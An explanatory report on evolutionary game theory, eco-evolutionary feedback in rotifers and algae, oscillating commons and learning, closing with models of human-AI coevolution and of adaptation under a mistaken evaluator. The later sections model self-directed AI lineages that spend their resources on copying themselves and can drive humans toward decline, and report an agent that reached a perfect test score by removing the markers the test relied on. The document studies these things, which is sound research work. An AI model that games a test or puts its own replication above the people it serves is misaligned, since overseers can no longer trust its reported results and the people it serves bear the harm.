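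Early selection doesn't always favour the strategy that wins mixed encounters. Robson and Vega-Redondo, as described by Roca and colleagues, found that in games like the stag hunt, a population settles on the outcome that is better for both players when everyone meets one random partner before selection acts. Earlier work in which everyone plays everyone had found that the population settles on the safer outcome. Robson and Vega-Redondo's result probably differs from that of the one-pair model because everyone has played, so selection can compare successful pairs of cooperators with pairs of defectors. Miekisz later showed that the outcome also depends on the population's size and mutation rate.

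Another exception is the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Players who reject low offers lose money, so selection should eliminate them. In Roca and colleagues' simulation, each of 1,000 agents has a minimum it will accept and offers others that same amount. After every s games, a copy of the richest agent replaces the poorest, sometimes with a slightly different minimum.

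Even when all agents started out willing to accept anything, the average minimum offer they would accept rose to around 40% of the money. Slow selection also produces fair offers in this version. But when an agent's offer and minimum evolve separately, both fall almost to zero under slow selection and stay close to the earlier values under fast selection. Roca and colleagues attribute this to chance, which has more influence when few agents have played. The copying rule also helps, because a new agent inherits the richest agent's savings and is unlikely to become the poorest before others like it appear.

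## Predators, prey and games that change their own payoffs

The games in the last section had fixed payoffs, so players could affect how often they met a cooperator but not what cooperating was worth. Many populations change the environment that selects among them. Grazers thin out the plants they eat, which favours plants that taste bad, and these plants then feed fewer grazers. Biologists call this loop *eco-evolutionary feedback* when the population, its environment and selection all change at similar speeds.

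Models often leave the loop out. Jones and Ellner (2003), in *Evolutionary tradeoff and equilibrium in an aquatic predator-prey system*, note that ecologists have conventionally treated changes in population size as fast and evolution as slow, so most of their models ignore evolution. This is another case of timescale separation, and an experiment with algae and the animals that eat them in a small aquarium showed how much it can miss.

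### Algae that evolve while rotifers eat them

Rotifers are microscopic animals that feed on algae. In a study published in 2003, Takehito Yoshida and colleagues kept both in *chemostats*. *Cryptic Population Dynamics*, a later study of the same system, describes a chemostat as a vessel into which a pump continuously feeds sterile liquid while old liquid flows out, carrying some algae and rotifers with it. The fresh liquid contains little nitrogen, which limits algal growth, and the supply of algae limits the rotifers.

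Predator and prey numbers in such a vessel tend to rise and fall in cycles. When algae are plentiful, rotifers multiply and eat most of them. The rotifers then starve, and the algae recover. Because rotifers need time to multiply, their numbers peak about a quarter of a cycle after the algae.

Yoshida and colleagues varied whether the algae could evolve. Some vessels contained a single clone, so all the algae were genetically identical and selection had no variation to act on. Others contained several clones, some of them better defended against rotifers but worse at competing with other algae.

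| Algae in the vessel | Length of the cycles | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| One clone | short | Rotifers peak a quarter of a cycle after the algae |
| Several clones | long | Rotifers are most common when algae are close to their scarcest |

A model that allowed the algae to evolve had predicted both patterns. When there are several clones and rotifers are common, the rotifers eat the undefended algae and the defended clones take over. Rotifers can hardly use the defended algae, so they keep declining although algae are plentiful. Once few rotifers remain, defence is no longer useful, and the undefended algae outcompete the defended ones. The rotifers don't recover until then, and this delay lengthens the cycle and puts the two populations almost exactly out of step.

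According to *Cryptic Population Dynamics*, three possible causes other than evolution do not produce the long cycles. These are changes in how well the rotifers' eggs survive, in the algae's quality as food and in the algae's physiology. Experiments with distinguishable clones also showed that the mix of clones changed in parallel with the total number of algae.

The same study found vessels in which the number of rotifers rose and fell while the total number of algae hardly changed. Suppose the defended algae increase from 20 to 80 units while the undefended ones fall from 80 to 20. The total is still 100, but the rotifers' usable food has fallen by three quarters. Someone who counted only total algae and rotifers might conclude that the two were unrelated. The study calls these *cryptic* dynamics. A count of AI agents could mislead in the same way, because the total can stay steady while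 the versions that are running change completely.

According to *Roadmap on biology in time varying environments*, how much prey give up to defend themselves determines which pattern appears. The paper adds that new defended mutants are few at first, so a model of their early spread has to allow for chance.

Evolution of the prey can also save the predator. *Change in prey genotype frequency rescues predator from extinction* describes an experiment with rotifers and algae in which salt was an added stress. When both defended and undefended algae were present, the number of rotifers fell, then recovered after the undefended algae increased. With only one algal clone, the rotifers steadily declined or steadily increased, depending on the clone. However, the link between undefended algae and rotifer growth was positive at only one of the salt concentrations tested.

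This kind of feedback is well established in laboratory experiments. *Testing the ecological consequences of evolutionary change using elements* notes that researchers have rarely tested it outside the laboratory, although the idea is more than fifty years old.

### Separating evolution from ecology

In the wild, nobody can remove evolution from half of the populations. Hairston, Ellner and colleagues (2005), in *Rapid evolution and the convergence of ecological and evolutionary time*, therefore proposed a way to split an observed change into two parts. Let X be the quantity of interest, such as a population's growth rate. Suppose that it depends on an inherited trait z and an environmental condition k. Then

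dX/dt = (∂X/∂z)(dz/dt) + (∂X/∂k)(dk/dt).

The first term is the effect of evolution. It multiplies how strongly X responds to the trait by how fast the trait is changing. The second term does the same for the environment.

In a constructed example, each rotifer has X = 0.5 × k × z offspring per day, where k is the amount of algae and z is the share that rotifers can eat. Over one week, the amount of algae rises from 2 to 3 units and the edible share falls from 80% to 40%.

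| | At the start | At the end | Contribution to the change in X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of algae, k | 2 | 3 | 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 = +0.30 |
| Edible share, z | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 × (−0.4) × 2.5 = −0.50 |
| Offspring per rotifer per day, X | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 |

Each contribution uses the average value of the other variable, 0.6 for the edible share and 2.5 for the algae. The overall change of −0.20 is the sum of two larger effects in opposite directions. Without evolution, the extra algae would have raised X to 1.20.

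Hairston and colleagues applied their method to two long series of field data. They estimated that evolutionary change had been 2.2 times as fast as ecological change in the finches that the Grants studied in the Galápagos, and about a quarter as fast in a population of copepods, which are small freshwater crustaceans. *The Newest Synthesis* (Schoener, 2011) reproduces the yearly figures for one of the finches, the medium ground finch, whose body and beak size changed over the same years as the supply of seeds.

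This method assumes that every change in the trait is inherited. *Does rapid evolution matter?*, a conference talk on the method, warns that it can seriously overestimate or underestimate the effect of evolution when traits also change through plasticity. Suppose a quarter of the fall in the edible share came from individual algae building up defences when they sensed rotifers. Evolution would then account for −0.375 of the change in X and plasticity for −0.125, but the two-part method would attribute the whole −0.50 to evolution. The talk proposes a three-part method that treats inherited and non-inherited changes separately.

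Explaining why a group of AI agents has improved requires considering the same three causes. If a company's invoice agents become more accurate, the invoices may have become easier, the company may have replaced some versions, or the agents may have collected more notes.

### A commons that fills and empties

A game can contain the same kind of loop if the players' choices change a shared resource and the state of the resource changes the payoffs. Joshua Weitz and colleagues published such a model in 2016. Let x be the share of players who cooperate by using the resource sparingly, and let n be its state, from 0 (exhausted) to 1 (full). They assume that overuse pays when the resource is full and restraint pays when it is exhausted. These payoffs to the player choosing the row fit that description:

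| | Full, partner cooperates | Full, partner defects | Exhausted, partner cooperates | Exhausted, partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

In a full commons, a defector earns 1 + x more than a cooperator on average. In an exhausted one, a cooperator earns 1 + x more. In between, the game is a mixture of the two, so the cooperators' advantage is (1 + x)(1 − 2n). The two equations are

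dx/dt = ε x(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − 2n)

dn/dt = n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)]

The first equation is the replicator equation, where ε is again the speed of selection, now relative to how fast the environment changes. In the second, cooperators restore the resource and defectors deplete it, and θ is how much one cooperator restores for each unit that one defector removes. If θ = 2, the resource grows whenever more than a third of the players cooperate.

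The commons then goes round in four phases. The rates in the table are for ε = 1.

| Phase | Example | Change in cooperators, dx/dt | Change in the commons, dn/dt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly full, many cooperators | x = 0.6, n = 0.8 | −0.23: defecting pays | +0.13: still filling |
| Nearly full, few cooperators | x = 0.1, n = 0.8 | −0.06: defecting still pays | −0.11: emptying |
| Nearly exhausted, few cooperators | x = 0.1, n = 0.2 | +0.06: cooperating now pays | −0.11: still emptying |
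| Nearly exhausted, many cooperators | x = 0.6, n = 0.2 | +0.23: cooperating still pays | +0.13: filling again |

The players always respond correctly to the current payoffs, but their actions affect the commons only after a delay. Weitz and colleagues called the result an *oscillating tragedy of the commons*.

With these payoffs, the cycles neither grow nor die out. If the commons starts half full with 60% cooperators, the share of cooperators swings between 14% and 60%, and the commons between 25% and 75% full. If the share of cooperators starts at 50% instead, the swings are smaller, with cooperators ranging from 20% to 50% and the commons from one third to two thirds full.

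Changing the speed of selection does not stop the cycles. Starting from the same 60% cooperators, the commons swings between 37% and 63% full when selection is four times as fast, and between 9% and 91% full when it is a quarter as fast. In this model, someone who assumed that players adjust instantly would predict that the commons stays close to half full, and would miss the cycle.

### When speed decides between a steady state and a cycle

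Andrew Tilman, Joshua Plotkin and Erol Akçay extended this approach in 2020 to environments that grow, decay or have tipping points of their own. They describe the payoffs by the incentive to *lead*, which is what a player gains by changing behaviour first, and the incentive to *follow*, which is what a player gains by changing once everyone else has. Both incentives exist in a full commons, where the change is towards overuse, and in an exhausted one, where it is towards restraint.

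In the payoffs above, the first player to overuse a full commons earns 5 instead of 3, so the incentive to lead is 2. If everyone else already overuses it, the last player gains 1 by joining them. In an exhausted commons, the incentive to lead the change to restraint is 1, and the incentive to follow is 2.

If all four incentives are positive, small swings around the middle grow when the product of the two incentives to follow is larger than the product of the two incentives to lead. Players then find a new behaviour more rewarding the more others adopt it, so they overshoot. When the product of the incentives to lead is larger, the gains from a new behaviour shrink as others adopt it, which damps the swings. Here both products are 2, so the cycles stay the same size.

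Weitz and colleagues found that an incentive to lead is also necessary for the commons to avoid permanent exhaustion. When the commons is depleted and everyone else defects, an individual must do better by cooperating than by defecting, or nobody has a reason to be the first to hold back.

In the Weitz model, the resource changes only through what players do to it. If it instead moves by itself towards a level that matches current use, following dn/dt = x − n, the speed of selection can determine the outcome. The pair of equations in the report's opening section is an example if y is read as the state of the commons, n. Type A's advantage was 4(x − ½) − 6(n − ½), which corresponds to incentives of 1 to lead and 5 to follow in both states. That system settled at one half when selection was slower than the environment (ε below 1) but did not settle when selection was faster.

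If we swap the incentives, so that leading brings 5 and following 1, the advantage becomes −4(x − ½) − 6(n − ½), and the system settles at every speed.

| | Resource changes only through use | Resource also returns towards a level of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Leading is the stronger incentive | settles at any speed | settles at any speed |
| Following is the stronger incentive | swings grow at any speed | settles if selection is slow, and cycles if it is fast |

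The ratio of speeds therefore matters only where following is the stronger incentive and the environment can correct itself, because slow selection leaves time for the correction. Measuring how quickly a population changes is of little use without knowing which case applies.

### Players that learn as the commons changes

Players who learn can change their behaviour without being replaced. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats natural selection and reinforcement learning as feedback loops at different scales, both of which can follow replicator-type equations.

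Learning can therefore act like faster selection. If players look only at their current payoffs and learn in small steps, x is the probability that a player cooperates and ε is the speed of learning. In the example with strong incentives to follow, the commons settles when the population changes only through replacement, at ε = 0.2. It doesn't settle when members learn ten times as fast, at ε = 2.

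Learning can also have the opposite effect, because a learner can take the future into account. Geng and colleagues show this with a donation game that has two states. Cooperating costs a player c in both states, but the partner gains b_A in the productive state and only b_B in the degraded one. The next round is in the productive state if both players cooperate and in the degraded state otherwise. Players discount future payoffs by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, per round.

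Suppose that both players always cooperate, and one considers defecting once in the productive state. Defecting saves c now. In the next round, the player receives b_B instead of b_A, after which cooperation restores the productive state. Defecting is therefore not worthwhile if

γ(b_A − b_B) > c, or γ > c/(b_A − b_B).

With the values Geng and colleagues use, a cost of 1 and benefits of 5 and 2, γ must exceed one third. The comparison is the same in the degraded state, where cooperating once lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises it by 3 in the next round. In 100 simulated runs with γ = 0.999, agents that started out defecting consistently learned to cooperate in both states.

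Cooperating in the productive state and defecting in the degraded one requires less patience (γ above c/b_A, or 0.2). But this strategy is fragile, because agents sometimes explore by choosing at random, and one accidental defection leaves both players defecting in the degraded state.

Mutual defection is also stable, so the agents needed luck to leave it. Because each update estimated values from a batch of 64 sampled interactions, the estimates fluctuated. These fluctuations shrink with the square root of the batch size, much as chance matters less in larger populations. In a separate stag hunt that started with mutual defection, smaller batches led to cooperation sooner.

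This foresight helps less in larger groups. In a version where k players share a public good, the chance of degradation equals the share of players who defect, so one defector among many does little damage. Cooperation in both states is stable only if

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B),

where r_A and r_B are the factors by which the group multiplies contributions in the two states. With their values of 2.8 and 1.2, the limit is 4.4, or groups of four. In a commons with thousands of users, like the one Weitz and colleagues modelled, a single learner has almost no effect on the resource and so little reason to hold back for the sake of its future.

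Exploration can dampen the cycles even in a large population. In their paper on actor-critic learning, Geng and colleagues found that learners who never explore cannot settle on a stable mixture of actions. In a two-state version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins exactly what the other loses, giving more weight to future rewards turned regular cycles into chaos, and exploration made the players converge. In a prisoner's dilemma whose environment responded to the players, a moderate amount of exploration removed mutual defection as a resting point, so learning always led to the cooperative outcome.

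Their exploration term pulls the relative preference for two actions back towards indifference at a rate η. When this term is added to the Weitz equations above with ε = 1 and η = 0.1, the endless cycles shrink until the system settles with a third of the players cooperating and the commons 53% full. Whether learning stabilises a commons or makes it oscillate therefore depends on how fast the players learn, how much they explore and how much each can affect the resource. Neither paper by Geng and colleagues runs learning and selection at the same time, so experiments have yet to test these combinations.

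### Humans as the slow population

The environment in such a game can itself be a population. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model humans and AI systems that affect each other's growth. They measure time in human generations, each containing M AI generations. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment and lasts from three months to a year. A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, so M is about 25 to 120 today.

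The main assumptions are these:

- An *AI instance* is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard model. It lasts one generation and leaves copies in the next.
- A lineage passes on one number, the *aligned share* f. This is the probability that an instance spends part of its resources on a service to humans. Otherwise the instance is *self-directed* and uses everything to make more copies. Instances choose independently and do not learn while in use.
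- In any AI generation there is a probability p of a shock, such as a failure of shared weights or hardware, which hits every instance at once. Shocks in different generations are independent.
- Humans restore an aligned instance after a shock with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. A lineage may also be able to restore itself.
- Aligned activity raises human population growth and self-directed activity lowers it. Both effects become stronger as the number of AI instances per person rises.

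Selection can favour some aligned activity even though it uses some of an AI lineage's resources. Suppose that shocks come once in 20 generations on average and humans restore only aligned instances. In normal times, a self-directed instance leaves 2 copies and an aligned one leaves 1.8. In a shock, an aligned instance leaves one copy and a self-directed one leaves none. Over 20 generations with one shock, a fully aligned lineage grows to 1.8¹⁹, or about 71,000, copies for each starting instance. A lineage with an aligned share of one half grows to 1.9¹⁹ × 0.5, or about 99,000. A fully self-directed lineage dies out in the first shock. The mixed lineage grows the most, through a form of bet-hedging, because a shock hits every instance of a lineage at once.

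The aligned share with the fastest long-run growth is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1),

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. Here c is the fraction of resources that an aligned instance gives up. The capacities h_A and h_H are the average copies that an instance gains after a shock from its own lineage's repairs and from human help. In the example, p is 0.05, c is 0.1 and the last two terms are zero, so f* is one half. Mistakes by humans reduce it, because self-directed instances then receive help without paying for it. Self-repair reduces it too. If the lineage can restore itself 20% as well as humans can, f* falls to 0.31, and above about 53% it is zero.

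This share may not be enough for humans. Suppose one unit of aligned activity helps human growth twice as much as one unit of self-directed activity harms it. If the effect of AI keeps growing with its numbers, at least a third of AI activity must be aligned to keep human growth from turning negative. In the model, when AI can outgrow humans without their help, a share above this threshold lets both populations grow without limit, and a share below it eventually drives the human population towards zero.

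The feedback appears when the help AI gets from humans depends on how many humans there are. If AI lineages can restore themselves, human decline weakens the reason to help humans, which speeds up the decline. If the lineages cannot restore themselves, human decline leaves AI without repairs. In a simulation of this second case, AI grew and humans declined, then shocks cut AI down and humans recovered, and then AI grew again. This resembles the rotifers with a single algal clone, since the favoured aligned share stayed at 20% and only the population sizes changed.

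When AI can restore itself, humans and AI can end up in a race. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with p = 0.1, c = 0.2 and the same starting point but different shocks. The aligned share needed was 32%. With a human restoring capacity of 1 and an AI capacity of 0.5, the formula gives a share of only 1%, and the share passes 32% when human capacity reaches about 2.9. Humans therefore had to multiply before AI became numerous enough to harm them, and they did so within ten human generations in 52% of the runs. In one successful run, five shocks held AI back in the first human generation, while a failed run had only one shock in that generation.

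These results rely on simulations of the race in which every AI instance has the best share f* for the current conditions as soon as those conditions change. Lo and Zhao call this a *time-scale approximation* and examine how good it is. If the best type starts out at a fraction z of a rival's numbers, and its long-run growth rate is higher by d per generation, it needs at least ln(1/z)/d generations on average to catch up. In the example with one shock in 20 generations, the half-aligned type grows faster than the fully aligned one by only 0.017 per generation. If it starts out a hundred times rarer, it needs at least 280 AI generations on average to catch up, or at least 910 if the rival's aligned share is 75%.

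They also simulated what happens after humans stop controlling which AI systems may spread. The population was largely aligned at that point, after 40 generations of penalties for self-directed behaviour and rewards for aligned behaviour. With 50 AI generations per human generation, the aligned share averaged at least 87% over the first human generation in each of three cases, but its long-run values were 48%, 20% and 38%. The median time to get within five percentage points of the long-run value ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations (roughly 300 to 1,350 years).

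Selection can be slow even when it runs for 50 generations within one human generation, because the growth advantages are so small. This undermines the race result, which came from simulations that assumed instant adjustment and in which the race ended within ten human generations. The two sets of simulations use different values, so their times are not exactly comparable. But if selection took even a few human generations to shift behaviour, the aligned share would stay near its starting value while the race was decided. A population that began with little aligned activity would then do worse than the 52% figure, and one that humans had already made largely aligned would do better for centuries.

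The delay can also be misleading, because a population that looks aligned after control ends may be moving towards a much lower aligned share. In the case where the long-run share is 20%, it falls below the one third that humans needed in that simulation.

If all the instances of a lineage act together, as copies of one model might, a mixture no longer protects the lineage, and selection favours either full alignment or none. The likely size of the aligned share is also uncertain. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they chose for illustration, and the share was high enough for humans in 2.4% of them. When humans also gave aligned instances extra resources worth 20% of normal output, the figure was 36.4%. They warn that these are not probabilities of real outcomes, mainly because nobody has data on how often such shocks occur.

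The times of 600 to 2,200 generations apply to selection among existing types that never change. A developer can change a model's behaviour in a single round of training, so a companion paper by the same two authors compares selection with inherited learning and with change that the agents direct themselves. Faster change would justify the shortcut only if it moved behaviour towards the share that helps a lineage spread, but a developer may be training towards something else.

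## A model of inherited learning and self-directed search

The companion paper, Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), compares three ways in which a population can adapt after its environment changes:

- selection alone, among lineages whose behaviour never changes;
- selection with inherited learning, in which individuals also learn and pass on what they learned;
- selection with inherited learning and search, in which individuals also try out variants of themselves and keep the best one.

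The paper is a preprint dated 20 November 2026. Its two authors say they reviewed the drafts and that ChatGPT and Claude supplied derivations of several of the mathematical results.

### Two actions and one shared environment

An individual chooses between two actions, a and b. In each generation one of the two succeeds, and it is the same one for everybody. Individuals that chose it leave m offspring, and the others leave none. Action a succeeds with probability p. All members of a lineage inherit the same behaviour, a probability f of choosing a, so in a large lineage a share f of them choose a.

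Suppose m = 2 and p = 0.8. In a lineage with f = 0.5, half the members always choose the successful action, so the lineage stays the same size. A lineage with f = 0.8 grows by a factor of 1.6 when a succeeds and shrinks to 0.4 of its size when b does. In five typical generations, a succeeds four times and b once, so the lineage grows by a factor of 1.6⁴ × 0.4 = 2.62, or about 21% per generation. If every member of a lineage chooses a, the lineage doubles each generation until b succeeds, and then it dies out.

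The average logarithm of a lineage's growth is ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f), which is highest when f equals p. In 2011, Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo derived this rule, called *probability matching*, which is another case of bet-hedging.

Lo and Zhao measure how badly a lineage is adapted by its *growth regret*, the average log growth that it loses by not matching p:

regret = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

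This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each action, it takes the logarithm of the true chance of success divided by the chance the lineage gives it. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the action's true chance of success. John Kelly showed in 1956 that the same formula gives the growth a gambler loses by betting according to the wrong probabilities.

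| Probability of choosing a, when a succeeds 80% of the time | Long-run growth per generation (m = 2) | Growth regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.193 |
| 0.7 | 1.18 | 0.026 |
| 0.8 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.16 | 0.044 |
| 1 | dies out | infinite |

Near the best behaviour, regret grows with the square of the error, so small errors add little regret. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the measure to one situation at a time, where an AI agent chooses between completing a task and keeping to a rule. Situations that arise often count for more. A lineage that rules out an action the environment sometimes rewards has infinite regret, as in the last row of the table. But if the environment never rewards an action, the best lineage never takes it, so mixing is not always necessary.

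The population begins in an environment where p is 0.5, and then p changes permanently to 0.8. (These numbers are for a worked example; the preprint's simulations change p from 0.4 to 0.6.) Most individuals still belong to the old lineage, with f = 0.5, but a small share belongs to an adapted lineage that already has f = 0.8 and keeps it. The population grows as a single lineage with the average f would, so its regret depends only on that average. If the two lineages are equally common, the average is 0.65 and the regret is 0.054.

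### How long selection takes by itself

When a succeeds, the adapted lineage grows 1.6 times as much as the old one, and when b succeeds, 0.4 times as much. The average logarithm of this ratio is

D = 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.193.

D is the adapted lineage's growth advantage, and it equals the regret of the old behaviour. Once the adapted lineage is common, the old lineage's share shrinks on average by a factor of e^(−D) per generation. Regret shrinks with the square of that share, so it falls at a rate of 2D, or 0.386, and each generation has about 68% of the previous generation's regret.

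The adapted lineage first has to become common. As in the previous section, the leading term in this delay is ln(1/q)/D generations, where q is the lineage's initial share. This gives about 24 generations for a share of 1% and about 72 for one in a million. Lo and Zhao call the delay the *seed penalty*. Starting from 1%, the adapted lineage takes roughly 24 generations to become as common as the old one. Cutting regret to 1% of its initial value takes longer, between 36 and 39 generations on average by the bounds in their proof. If a generation lasts 60 days, the average time between recent Claude Opus releases, 24 generations take about four years.

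### Why inherited learning weakens selection

With inherited learning, the old lineage closes a fixed share L of the remaining gap in each generation:

new f = f + L × (0.8 − f).

L combines how much individuals learn in a lifetime with how much of it they pass on. If L is 0.2, the old lineage's behaviour goes from 0.5 to 0.56 in one generation and to 0.608 in the next. Each generation, the gap to the optimum shrinks by a factor of 1 − L and regret by a factor of (1 − L)², so regret falls at a long-run rate of −2 ln(1 − L). This is faster than selection alone when L exceeds 1 − e^(−D), which is about 0.175 here.

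With L at 0.2, regret falls to 1% of its initial value in 11 or 12 generations. It makes almost no difference whether the adapted lineage starts at 1% of the population or is absent, because reducing regret no longer depends on a better lineage replacing the old one.

Selection continues throughout, but the adapted lineage loses its advantage as the other lineage catches up:

| Generation | Behaviour of the learning lineage (L = 0.2) | Growth advantage of the adapted lineage |
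|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.193 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.128 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.085 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.003 |

Summed over infinitely many generations, the adapted lineage's advantage is only 0.57, so in a typical run a lineage that starts at 1% ends at about 1.8%. Even with success in every generation, it would never pass 8%. This is the hiding effect, made permanent by inheritance because the learners' offspring are born with nearly the right behaviour.

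Slow learning can therefore make long-run adaptation slower than no learning at all. If L is 0.1, the rate is 0.211, compared with 0.386 for selection alone, because learning removes most of the adapted lineage's advantage before it has spread. But when that lineage starts at 1% of the population, the slow learners reach 1% of the initial regret in about 24 generations, well ahead of selection alone. Selection alone catches up only when regret has fallen to about a hundred-thousandth of its initial value, which hardly matters in practice. So the threshold of 0.175 is a poor guide when the adapted lineage is rare.

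The preprint's simulations support this. Lo and Zhao set L to 0.1, started the adapted lineage at one individual in 10,000, and averaged the results over 200,000 runs. The search column shows results for one variant per generation, which can close up to half of the gap.

| Regret left | Selection alone | With inherited learning | With learning and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 generations | 11 | 3.4 |
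| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 |

In this example, the long-run rates for selection and learning are not very different, at 0.162 and 0.211. The seed penalty accounts for about 114 of the 145 generations that selection takes. With L at 0.01, the learners need 223 generations to reach 1% of the initial regret, so selection is faster even when the adapted lineage is this rare.

### What search adds

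In the third mechanism, which Lo and Zhao call *agent-directed evolution*, the old lineage makes n variants of its behaviour in each generation. Each variant closes a random fraction, between 0 and r, of the remaining gap to the best behaviour. The *reach* r is the largest fraction one variant can close, so a small r represents a hard problem. An outside evaluator picks the variant closest to the best behaviour, and that variant then learns as before.

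If r is 0.5, a single variant closes a quarter of the gap on average, and the best of five closes about 42%. Let U be the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. Search and learning together leave a share (1 − L)(1 − rU) of the gap, so the long-run rate becomes

−2 ln(1 − L) + 2G, where G is the average of −ln(1 − rU).

| In the worked example, with L = 0.2 and r = 0.5 | Long-run rate | Regret left after each generation |
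|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 0.386 | 68% |
| Inherited learning | 0.446 | 64% |
| Learning and 1 variant | 1.060 | 35% |
| Learning and 5 variants | 1.538 | 21% |
| Learning and 10 variants | 1.664 | 19% |
| Learning and unlimited variants | 1.833 | 16% |

Adding variants always raises the rate, but the size of the gain depends on reach. Going from 10 variants to 10,000 raises the rate from 1.66 to 1.83 when r is 0.5. When r is 1, so that one lucky variant can land almost exactly on the best behaviour, it raises the rate from 6.3 to 20. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that roughly 10,000 agents working at once had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Those agents shared their findings and built on them, whereas the model's variants are independent, so we can't use the formula to work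 out how much the extra agents contributed.

An agent stops adding variants much earlier when each one uses resources. Suppose learning uses 1 unit per generation and each variant another 0.05. The total resources needed to adapt are then roughly proportional to (1 + 0.05n) divided by the rate. In the worked example, this total is lowest at four variants. With L at 0.1, the preprint gives nine variants when r is 1, five when r is 0.5 and three when r is 0.2. The agent searches less on hard problems because each extra variant achieves less. When r is as low as 0.005, it does best not to search at all.

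The term "agent-directed" overstates the agent's role, since the agent decides only n. The authors acknowledge that learning, reach and the evaluator's standard stay the same in every generation. If an AI system improved its own ability to learn, L would rise over time and the rates above would not apply.

### An evaluator with the wrong target

So far the evaluator has compared variants with the behaviour that is really best. Lo and Zhao then let search, evaluation and learning all aim at a different value, while success in the environment still depends on the real one. In the worked example, let the evaluator's target be 0.95 instead of 0.8. With learning alone, at L = 0.2, the lineage goes through these stages:

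| Generation | Probability of choosing a | Regret measured against the evaluator's target | Real regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.193 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.092 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.016 | 0.046 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.0003 | 0.124 |

The evaluator's figures improve steadily, but the lineage passes the best behaviour at generation 5 and then keeps getting worse, with its regret levelling off at 0.140. Someone who watched only those figures would have no reason to stop.

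Search brings the lineage to the target sooner but doesn't reduce the real regret it ends with. If the target is 0.7, the lineage comes within 0.01 of it after 14 generations of learning alone, about 6 with one variant per generation and about 4 with ten. The real regret settles at 0.026 in all three cases.

Selection can still correct the population because it depends on outcomes in the environment, not on the evaluator. The adapted lineage keeps its behaviour of 0.8 and slowly outgrows the misguided one. Its advantage equals the misguided lineage's remaining regret, so smaller evaluator mistakes take longer to correct. The last column gives the leading term of the correction time for an adapted lineage that starts at 1% of the population.

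| Evaluator's target (best behaviour: 0.8) | Lasting regret of the misguided lineage | Generations until selection corrects the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.140 | 33 |
| 0.70 | 0.026 | 180 |
| 0.78 | 0.0012 | 3,900 |

A small mistake takes longer to correct but does less damage per generation, and over the whole correction the two effects cancel out. The adapted lineage starts as 1% of the population, so the population can never fall more than a hundredfold behind one that was adapted from the start. The loss approaches that limit as the adapted lineage takes over, whatever the size of the evaluator's mistake. With a correct evaluator and L at 0.2, the population would typically lose less than a factor of two.

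This correction depends on an adapted lineage that nobody has trained towards the wrong target. If a developer retrains every version against the same faulty test and withdraws the older ones, selection has no such lineage left to favour. Customers can then avoid the mistake only by switching to a developer whose tests don't share it.

Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that rewrite their own code. One agent got a perfect score on a test for false claims of tool use by removing the markers that the test relied on, but the underlying problem remained. A commercial coding model that its developer retrains every few hours has also had a faulty training target in real use. Lo and Zhao also cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that training harder against a learned measure of quality can widen the gap between the measure and actual quality.

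### Which results depend on the assumptions

Because the model has no mutation, the seed penalty has no upper limit. If one offspring in 10,000 switched to the adapted behaviour in every generation, the delay under selection in the worked example would never be much longer than about 48 generations, however rare the adapted lineage was at first. A population with no adapted members would also adapt eventually. The delay could still be long compared with the time learning takes, so inherited learning would keep its advantage from a rare start.

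A more important assumption is that learning always moves towards the best behaviour. Members of the population can't observe that behaviour, only which action succeeded. Suppose instead that a lineage moves a fifth of the way towards a whenever a succeeds, and a fifth towards b whenever b succeeds. Its behaviour then averages 0.8 in the long run but keeps fluctuating, because successes of a raise it and successes of b lower it.

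This leaves a lasting regret of about 0.08 at L = 0.2 and about 0.03 at L = 0.1. Faster learning then gets close to the best behaviour sooner but settles further from it, so the ranking of long-run rates no longer holds. Selection also persists, because the adapted lineage keeps an advantage of 0.08 per generation and takes a little under 60 generations to grow from 1% to half of the population.

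In the model, every variant in the search also moves the lineage towards the best behaviour, whereas most changes to a working system do not improve it. If each variant could move the lineage towards or away from the best behaviour with equal chance, by up to half of the gap, a single variant would add only 0.09 to the rate instead of 0.61, and two variants would add 0.44 instead of 0.84. With very many variants the gain approaches the same limit under either assumption, so only the large benefit of a few variants depends on every variant being an improvement.

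The benefit of additional variants depends entirely on the evaluator. If it picked at random, ten variants would be no better on average than one. The wrong-target result covers an evaluator with a consistent error. The paper doesn't address an evaluator that is right on average but often wrong in a single comparison, which would fall somewhere between a perfect evaluator and a random one.

Finally, the model's environment changes only once. If the chance that behaviour a succeeds instead switched between 0.8 and 0.2 every generation, and each lineage learned towards the behaviour that was best in its parents' time, the inherited learning would always be out of date.

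| Share of the gap closed per generation, L | Average regret when the environment switches every generation |
|---|---|
| 0 (no learning) | 0.193 |
| 0.2 | 0.235 |
| 0.5 | 0.335 |

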